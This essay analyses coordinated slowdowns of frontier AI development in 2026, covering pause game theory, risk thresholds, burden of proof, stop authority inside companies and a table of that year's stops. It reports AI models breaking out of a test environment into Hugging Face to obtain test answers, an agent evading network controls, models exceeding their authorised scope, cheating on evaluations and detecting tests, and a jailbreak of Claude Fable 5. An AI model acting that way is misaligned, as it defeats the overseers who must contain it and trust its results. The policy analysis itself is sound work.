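# Who decides when AI risk is too severe, and who makes a slowdown hold

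## Why can't each developer simply slow down when it sees danger?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In 2026 the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Chinese companies are not far behind. During the year, senior people at most of them said that development may need to slow and that no single company can make that happen. The claim that no company can do this alone needs an argument, because a company that thinks its next model is dangerous is free not to build it.

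### What a developer can stop

A developer can stop work at three points. The first is training, the weeks or months in which thousands of specialised chips adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights) until it performs well. The second is internal use, when staff test the model and use it for the company's own code and research, sometimes long before any outsider sees it. The third is release, when the company opens the model to customers or, in some cases, publishes the weights, which nobody can then take back.

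A developer that slows down only at public release can still use the model it withholds to build the next one, and models already do a large part of that work. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase in May. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test answers. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that one of the two was a research prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

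People also mean different things by slowing down. The mildest form is pacing, in which developers keep training but deliberately slow the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. A company might, for example, have to wait for outside testers before it starts a larger training run. A pause temporarily stops specified work, such as larger training runs, and a coordinated pause is one that several developers or states observe under the same conditions. A ban outlaws the work with no end date. Pacing is the easiest of these to agree to but probably the hardest to police, because someone has to decide what pace is acceptable.

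### The collective action problem

A developer that slows down when it sees danger loses money and time, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explain in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* why the lost time may hurt more. The first company to reach the market can win customers who then find it expensive to switch, and can secure scarce chips, data and researchers. If a developer's rivals keep going while it tests, it loses that position. The danger also remains, because the rivals are building what it was worried about.

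Askell and her two co-authors, all at OpenAI when they wrote, treat this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party expects to do better for itself by defecting. By cooperating, they mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, which companies can do while still competing on everything else. Drug makers also gain from speed, yet they generally don't cut safety to get ahead of each other. Askell and her co-authors think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug makers pay for much of the harm a bad product causes. They judged these pressures to be weaker for AI.

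Two tables illustrate the logic with invented numbers. Askell and colleagues use letters in their version. Companies A and B each choose to pause or to race. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

**Illustration: the prisoner's dilemma**

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

**Illustration: the stag hunt**

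| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt is named for two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. Its table differs from the prisoner's dilemma table only in what a company gets if it races while the other pauses. That company gets 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt, where it would have done better by pausing too.

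If A believes B will pause with probability p, then in the prisoner's dilemma A expects 3p from pausing and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from racing. Racing is better by 1 whatever p is, so better information about B doesn't change A's choice. In the stag hunt, A still expects 3p from pausing but only 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing, so pausing is better when p is above one half. A therefore pauses if it is 60 per cent confident that B will pause (1.8 against 1.6) but races if it is only 40 per cent confident (1.2 against 1.4), even though both companies would prefer pausing together to any other outcome.

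So companies in a stag hunt need only assurance, meaning a way for each to be confident that the other has really stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, they need penalties. If someone can enforce a penalty of more than 1 for racing on both companies, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. A penalty of 2 that applies only to a company that races while the other pauses turns the prisoner's dilemma into the stag hunt, and the companies still need assurance.

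Some evidence from older industries suggests that penalties matter. American nuclear operators run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally rate above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because the government's nuclear regulator can monitor the operators' scheme and impose real sanctions.

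Assurance gets harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose a company has five rivals, each independently 90 per cent likely to comply with a pause, and one holdout (a developer that stays outside the pause or breaks its terms) is enough to make it fail. The chance that all five comply is about 59 per cent. If each is 85 per cent likely to comply, that chance falls to about 44 per cent, and with the stag hunt's payoffs racing is again the better choice.

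Companies may also disagree about the danger, in which case their payoffs differ. The most likely reason for a lone racer to get 2 rather than 4 is that it thinks its own system might escape its control, which makes a lead worth less to it. If A has this fear and B doesn't, A has the payoffs of the stag hunt and B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. B races whatever A does. A expects this and races too, so both end up with 1. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that a company that underrates the risk worsens the problem for cautious companies, because they expect it not to match their restraint.

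Companies expect to deal with each other again, so the threat of retaliation makes betrayal less attractive, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues therefore think payoff tables for a single round err on the side of pessimism. They add in a note, however, that very rapid AI progress would make the situation more like a single round. Rapid progress is what worries people now and gives developers their strongest reason to want a pause, but it would also weaken the threat of retaliation that could help them keep to one.

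The analysis has weaknesses, several of which the paper lists. It assumes that being first is a large advantage, while some business research finds that latecomers often do better. Cooperation comes in degrees, a company can underinvest in safety without intending to, and it may be unclear whether a company has broken an agreement. One can also doubt that caution sets companies back as much as they believe. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks that each developer would gain, on purely selfish grounds, by moving resources from raw capability into safety work. If he is right, a fair amount of slowing needs no coordination, and the tables apply only to slowing beyond that amount.

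### How the question became practical in 2026

Calls to slow AI had come mainly from sceptics and academics before Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark, on 4 June 2026. According to Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, this made Anthropic the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Favaro and Clark write about recursive self-improvement, which in its full form means AI systems building their own more capable successors without human involvement. They say this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, and they want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development.

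Under Favaro and Clark's conditions, several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Checking would be hard because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. A credible pause also needs an agreed trigger, an agreed condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate, and Anthropic leaves all three open. Favaro and Clark concede that a single company could pause at once, but they think this would accomplish much less and mostly change who is in front.

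The essay doesn't make clear which of the two games Anthropic believes it is in. Favaro and Clark call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, which is the payoff of 4 in the prisoner's dilemma. But they also expect that Anthropic would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, as a company in a stag hunt would. The promise is weak evidence on its own, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make it without giving anything up if it thought the others would never meet the condition.

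On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers (later 1,386) published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want to be able to pause, with a third party's support, but do not want a pause now.

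The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, but support was uneven. An early tally that thezvi reproduces, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, shows that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. He found Musk's company conspicuously missing. When one unworried company is enough to set everyone racing, that company's absence matters more than another hundred signatures from Anthropic.

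The signatories also disagreed among themselves, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse, while Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wanted the means to enact a coordinated slowdown at short notice, or even an indefinite ban.

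Some of this reflects a disagreement about whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, and wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. That plan makes sense in a stag hunt. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that survival depends on coordinating. His remark fits either game, but if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, common knowledge and voluntary design will not be enough.

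Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement plays down the danger. He argued that phrases such as "emerging risks" let readers think of the security failures of 2026, while many signatories have the end of civilisation in mind. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous and thinks it was needed to get so many signatures. That compromise may have been reasonable, but it left the signatories without an agreed account of the risk that would justify using the tools.

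Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. When campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much. With current models, he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He said that pacing does not mean halting training.

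His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, Amodei says, and a writer for Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages such cooperation.
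3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express collected the replies, which came within a day or two. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. A day later he added that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work, and pointed to his company's own proposal for an industry-wide standards body.

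The agreement was real but covered less than it appeared to. Anthropic and OpenAI promised only the first step, embedded evaluators, and Musk's three words committed his company to nothing. Embedded evaluators let others see whether a company has slowed, but they don't require it to slow or penalize it for racing openly.

David Sacks, an investor and frequent critic of Amodei, asked why the companies wanted government help when they could agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. If they are in a stag hunt, he has a point, since companies that believe their own warnings could achieve much by letting each other's inspectors in. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement without penalties would not last. OpenAI paused some training after the July incident, and Anthropic disclosed a training delay on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic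 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). These delays suggest that a company can hold back for a while, but they don't show how long it would do so while a rival used the time to overtake it.

Neither Amodei's plan nor the employees' statement sets the terms a slowdown would need in order to hold. Someone must have the authority to trigger it, and the level of risk that calls for it must be agreed before companies are arguing over a particular model. Something must also bind the developers and states that would rather not join.

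## What level of risk would count as too severe?

Anthropic's June essay and the employees' July statement both left open what would trigger a slowdown. The trigger could be an event, a measurement or a decision. Developers who want to settle it in advance need a threshold, a fixed level at which some action is due.

There is no agreed number for how much risk is too severe. Governments already discuss thresholds as a policy tool, but Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that it remained unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Part of the difficulty is that people propose to measure quite different things.

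### What a threshold can measure

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A typical threshold is met when a model can give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI applied a threshold for cyberattacks in September when it designated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own research body, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that companies use thresholds to decide when a model needs more safeguards and when they should pause or restrict work on it. Both a developer's staff and outsiders with access to the model can test for a capability.

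A capability leads to harm only if someone wants to use it and the target is vulnerable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that tests are most useful for showing whether a capability exists, and much less useful for showing how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Models also reach the maximum score on many tests, and some can detect when they are being tested. The thresholds in company policies are also vague, because they refer to "meaningful uplift" (added help towards a harmful goal) without giving an amount.

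Computing power is far easier to count. A developer knows before a training run roughly how many arithmetic operations it will use, and the owner of the data centre can check. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵. A developer that exceeds either threshold takes on extra duties but does not have to stop training.

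*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would go further and make such a count the trigger for a pause. The authors, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, argue that capability tests miss failures nobody thought to look for, whereas a limit on computing power takes effect before the model exists. They concede that better methods will let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, then in a little over three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations will allow a model that would take 10²⁷ today. They propose an expert panel that would lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. The panel would need broad capability tests to do this, though not tests for particular dangers. A training limit also wouldn't stop a developer from running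 thousands of copies of a finished model on its own research.

Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of unchecked progress, which suggests a threshold based on speed. For example, a rule might require a slowdown once AI research had run at twice its earlier pace for six months. The companies would hold most of the evidence, because outsiders see the models a developer releases but not the experiments behind them. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see more.

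They would still need a way to measure research progress, and the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure. If programming takes up half of a project and AI makes it five times faster, the whole project takes 60 per cent of its former time, so the pace rises by two-thirds, well short of double. The pace could also double because the company bought twice as many chips. A rule that requires a sustained change would take effect late, since six months at double speed produces as much progress as a year at the old rate.

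Incidents are the most concrete thresholds, because something has already gone wrong and victims as well as developers can report it. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require this within 72 hours. Both laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They also count harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model's deception of its developer if the deception bypasses the developer's controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, the July break-in at Hugging Face, which caused no reported injuries, could qualify only as deception of that kind. Even that is arguable, because the definition excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour.

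Incident records are also patchy. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. Aviation became safer by learning from accidents, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible, and a threshold based on such a harm would be crossed too late to prevent it. Near misses are better triggers, if developers report them.

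People care about risk, the probability of a harm together with its size, and a risk threshold limits it directly. For example, it might state that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a given number of percentage points. Engineers have set limits of this sort for decades. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study divided a meltdown into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This method works when the ways a machine can fail are known and limited. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists missing historical data and failures without precedent among the obstacles to applying it to frontier AI. Companies have mostly not tried to set risk thresholds. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks (their published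 policies on thresholds and responses), all twelve got less than 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably. It therefore recommends using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

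1. A company or regulator states how much risk it will accept.
2. Analysts work out the scenarios in which a model could cause the harm.
3. They estimate how likely the harm would be if the model had a given capability and the planned safeguards were in place.
4. They put the capability threshold where the estimated risk reaches the accepted level, or lower, to leave a margin for error.

After that, testers only have to check for the capability, and nobody has to estimate, in the week before a release, how likely a catastrophe is.

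To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the accepted risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Fifty groups of novices try each year, and without AI each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The chance that any of them succeeds is then about 1 in 20,000 a year, so the capability threshold is the point at which AI doubles each group's chance. Safeguards raise that threshold. If they stop the model from helping nine groups in ten, the remaining groups could become eleven times as likely to succeed before the total risk reached the limit.

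The answer depends heavily on how many groups try, which no laboratory can measure. With five groups instead of fifty, AI could multiply each group's chance of success by 20 without pushing the risk over the limit. With 500, the risk would be 1 in 2,000, which is over the limit even without AI.

A rule could avoid that last problem by limiting only the risk that AI adds, but then someone has to choose what to compare the model with. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers use different baselines. A model looks more dangerous when compared with a search engine than with a rival's model already on sale. If every company uses the rival's model, four successive releases that each add 20 per cent to the risk of the one before will more than double the risk, though no single increase looks alarming. Several companies do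 measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lower standards across the industry. The comparison with no AI at all may not remain available either. Jackson and colleagues expect that, as attackers adopt AI in ways that are hard to see, only trials with recruited participants will show how much it helps them.

### Two results that are hard to read

In a trial of this kind published in February 2026, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices in a biology laboratory to work with or without help from AI. They found no significant difference on the main outcome. The estimated uplift was 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making novices anything from about a quarter less successful to more than two and a half times as successful.

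The threshold in the invented example, a doubling, lies inside that interval. If this is a conventional 95 per cent interval and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a ratio scale, the trial results leave a roughly 13 per cent chance that the true uplift is more than twofold. So "no significant difference" does not mean that the models were safe by this standard. To halve the width of the interval, researchers would need about four times as many novices, or some 600 people, and the models they tested might be obsolete by the time they published.

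METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, had a different problem in June. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The figure is lower if cheating counts as failure than if it counts as success. Both choices are defensible, because a model that cheats has not done the task, but cheating may require the same skills that make a model dangerous.

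If a rule required a pause once a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would trigger it under the two higher figures but not the lowest. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

The METR problem is easier to fix because developers could agree in advance how to score cheating. Even a poorly chosen rule would give everyone the same answer. An agreement like this would not make the biology trial more precise.

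### When the experts disagree

Evaluators could instead apply the risk threshold directly, with the same tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for an event that kills 1,000 people. This figure has precedent in other industries. Koessler and colleagues collect limits that these industries use for accidents of this size, and one British rule treats 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable.

Suppose the limit is a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and two experts study a new model. One puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a tenth of the limit, so the developer may proceed. The other puts it at 1 in 100, which is a hundred times the limit, so the developer must stop. Whoever picks the expert therefore decides, in effect, whether the developer may proceed.

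Consulting both experts does not remove the problem. The average of their estimates is about 1 in 200, fifty times the limit, because the larger estimate dominates. Their geometric mean, which forecasters often use, is about 1 in 3,200, still over the limit. If a third expert estimates 1 in 20,000, the median of the three is within the limit, but their ordinary average, about 1 in 300, is more than thirty times the limit. Before the estimates came in, a pause agreement would need both a rule for combining them and a voting rule for its evaluators.

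Experience will not settle the disagreement in time. If the pessimist's estimate of 1 in 100 a year is right, there is still a 90 per cent chance that ten years pass without the event. Rejecting that estimate by the usual statistical standard would take about 300 years without the event. A developer's clean record is therefore almost no evidence about risks of this size.

Better methods could narrow the range. Jackson and colleagues compare two, one that estimates each step of an attack separately and one that maps how the causes affect each other. Both need experts to supply many of the numbers. Most current models also assume that the numbers are independent, which is seldom true, because an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the next. A model with ten numbers has 45 pairs that might be related.

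The limit also has to specify whether it covers each developer or the whole industry. If six developers each run a risk of 1 in 10,000, the public faces about 6 in 10,000. A company can therefore meet a limit that the industry exceeds. An agreement could set one limit for the industry and divide it among the developers, which no company can do alone.

### What the law counts as severe

Lawmakers have been readier to put a number on the harm than on its probability.

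| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Harm that counts | How likely it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | "Foreseeable and material", with no figure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same, except that a fall in the value of shares is not damage | The same |
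| EU code of practice | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Systemic risks, including help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of control | Each company sets its own limit in advance |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Voluntary | "Severe" risks that would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards | Each company sets its own limit |

The two American definitions are narrower than their headline figures suggest. Under both, the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack that kills 60 people seems to fall outside both definitions if criminals direct the model closely, unless it involves such a weapon or an escape. So does harm that builds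 up over many small incidents.

New York's original RAISE Act set "critical harm" at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition. It also adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

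The European code instead has companies compare their estimates of risk with criteria they have already written down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable and based on what a model can do. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, so two companies can follow the code faithfully and accept very different risks, but neither can relax its standard just before a release. According to the official summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies use the result of this comparison to decide whether to proceed with development and use, as well as with putting a model on the market.

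The Seoul commitments, which 16 AI developers signed at a summit in May 2024, have the same weakness. The signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless they were adequately mitigated. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That promise is stronger than anything in the two American definitions, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can make them as loose as it likes.

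The figures companies publish can be much higher than the legal ones. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The worked example's 1,000 deaths would count as catastrophic under California law but fall short of OpenAI's definition.

### Must someone prove danger, or safety?

After the biology trial, there was still about a 13 per cent chance that AI had more than doubled a novice's success. That is not enough to stop a developer if critics must demonstrate danger, but the developer must wait if it has to demonstrate safety first. When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof will often decide the outcome.

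Current guidance differs on what has to be shown. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) quotes a passage from the US standards agency NIST that gives, as examples of unacceptable risk, cases where severe harms are actually occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Someone has to establish that one of these conditions holds. Under the EU code, according to CSET, companies are supposed to release a model only once all its systemic risks are at acceptable levels, so they have to show that the risks are acceptable.

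People who want evidence of danger before work is halted can argue that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe. Such a model has no fixed set of uses, and Jackson and colleagues accept that its possible failures are hard to list. A regulator who insisted on proof could block a developer indefinitely, which would amount to a ban that no legislature had passed. Delay also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to find. An official who can halt work without evidence can also use that power against a company the government dislikes. And people may learn little from an early stop, which was Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023.

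The case for showing safety first rests partly on what happens if the developer is wrong, because proof of the danger may come only when it is too late to act. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. Spread evenly over that period, that is between about 1 in 285 and 1 in 135 a year. This is one man's judgement. But even if it is ten times too high, the risk would still exceed a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for an event that kills 1,000 people, and the end of humanity would be incomparably worse.

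Incentives matter at least as much. Developers control access to their models and run most of the tests. If they have to stop only when somebody proves danger, they gain from testing badly, since a weak test is less likely to find any. Requiring them to show safety before they proceed gives them a reason to test well. Drug makers run large trials largely because they cannot sell a drug without them.

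Whether a risk justifies stopping depends on how much harm stopping would do and how much of the danger it would remove. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, H the harm it would do and L the loss from stopping. If stopping would remove the danger entirely, it is worthwhile when p is greater than L/H. For a catastrophe 100 times as harmful as the delay, that threshold is 1 per cent, which is far short of proof. But a company that stops while its rivals continue removes only part of the danger. If it removes a tenth, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. So a risk can be severe enough to justify a coordinated pause but not to justify one company stopping alone.

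For irreversible harms, the argument for showing safety first seems stronger, provided that safety means a risk below a stated tolerance. If it means no risk at all, the objection that this would mean waiting forever is correct. For harms that people can repair, it is more reasonable to proceed and learn from incidents, as most industries have done.

### What measurement cannot settle

Better tests could narrow the estimate of p, and better studies of attackers could show how many groups would try to build a weapon. Neither would show that a risk of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and 1 in 1,000 is not. Where to set the limit is a judgement about how much risk people should have to accept in return for the benefits, and two experts who agreed on every probability could still disagree about it.

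The worked example contains several such judgements. Its limit allows an average of one death every ten years, and no government would halt an industry over that. The tolerance is so strict because most people think 1,000 deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number spread over many accidents. They may be right, but no experiment could show it. It takes a similar judgement to choose between a rule that sometimes stops a safe model and one that sometimes lets a dangerous model through, or to lower a casualty threshold from 100 to 50, as New York did.

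The Frontier Model Forum accepts that risk thresholds involve "normative tradeoffs" and wants many parties to discuss them. Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ultimately define the thresholds. Their view is persuasive, because a developer gets much of the gain from a risky model but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will tend to accept more risk than the public would. But under both the EU code and the Seoul commitments, the developer decides.

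## Who decides inside the companies, and have they kept to their own rules?

When developers set their own limits, someone inside each company has to decide that a model has reached one and tell colleagues to stop. Stop authority is the power to halt training, internal use or release, not just to warn or advise. A worried chief executive can always use it, so the harder test of a company's rules is whether anyone else can use it when the chief executive wants to continue.

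### Who can order a halt

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February and has revised it several times since, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. Under the February version, the chief science officer (then Jared Kaplan), the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could each veto big advances in capability, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Trust is independent of management and investors, and its members hold no shares in the company. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined it in July (Anthropic, 2026).

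The board and the Trust matter most when Anthropic defends a decision by pointing to its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both must approve a Risk Report if the company is going ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk. An independent reviewer examines the report if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and if Anthropic judges that it has redacted a significant part of the published version. Anthropic says the Trust has also been able to request an outside review since April, and that it has the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Those reviewers can criticise the report but have no vote on the model.

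Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the four-member committee and that it could halt a release. Kolter would not tell the AP whether the committee had ever done so.

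Google DeepMind spreads the decision more widely. When a model nears one of the capability levels in its Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a response plan and corporate committees review it. The February 2025 version gives three examples of such committees, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, but it does not name one officer who makes the final decision. If a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with, Google DeepMind aims to tell the appropriate government authorities, but it does not promise them a veto.

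Under the companies' written rules, OpenAI's board committee is the clearest check on management at any of the three. But it can use its veto only on dangers it knows about. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May. They did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in.

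### The stops of 2026

At least six stops became public between June and the end of November.

| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | How long, and until what | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | A reported way around Fable's safeguards | US Commerce Department, for foreign users; Anthropic cut off everyone | 18 days, until the department lifted its order | OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch, at the government's request |
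| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy (August) | Followed the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Two weeks; OpenAI held its largest planned run until 28 August | Anthropic also paused some training, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments and outside cyber evaluations (August) | Followed break-ins by its own models | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | OpenAI paused the same summer, after its own incident |
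| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (September) | An agent evaded network controls | OpenAI | Open-ended, until OpenAI is confident of added safeguards | None known |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI | Open-ended when reported | None known |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model (November) | No incident; a higher internal standard | Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January, or longer if Anthropic is not satisfied | None known |

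Fable 5 differs from the other cases because the government ordered the stop. On 12 June, days after the launch, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The department gave national security as the reason. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a company the government trusted, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting Fable to ignore its safeguards.

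The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It probably did so because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Anthropic thought the order rested on a misunderstanding and called it disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. It restored Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations.

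Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, CNA reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Neither side explained what had changed technically, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government stopped a dangerous model or overreacted to a minor flaw. The order covered access to finished models and did not require Anthropic to stop training new ones.

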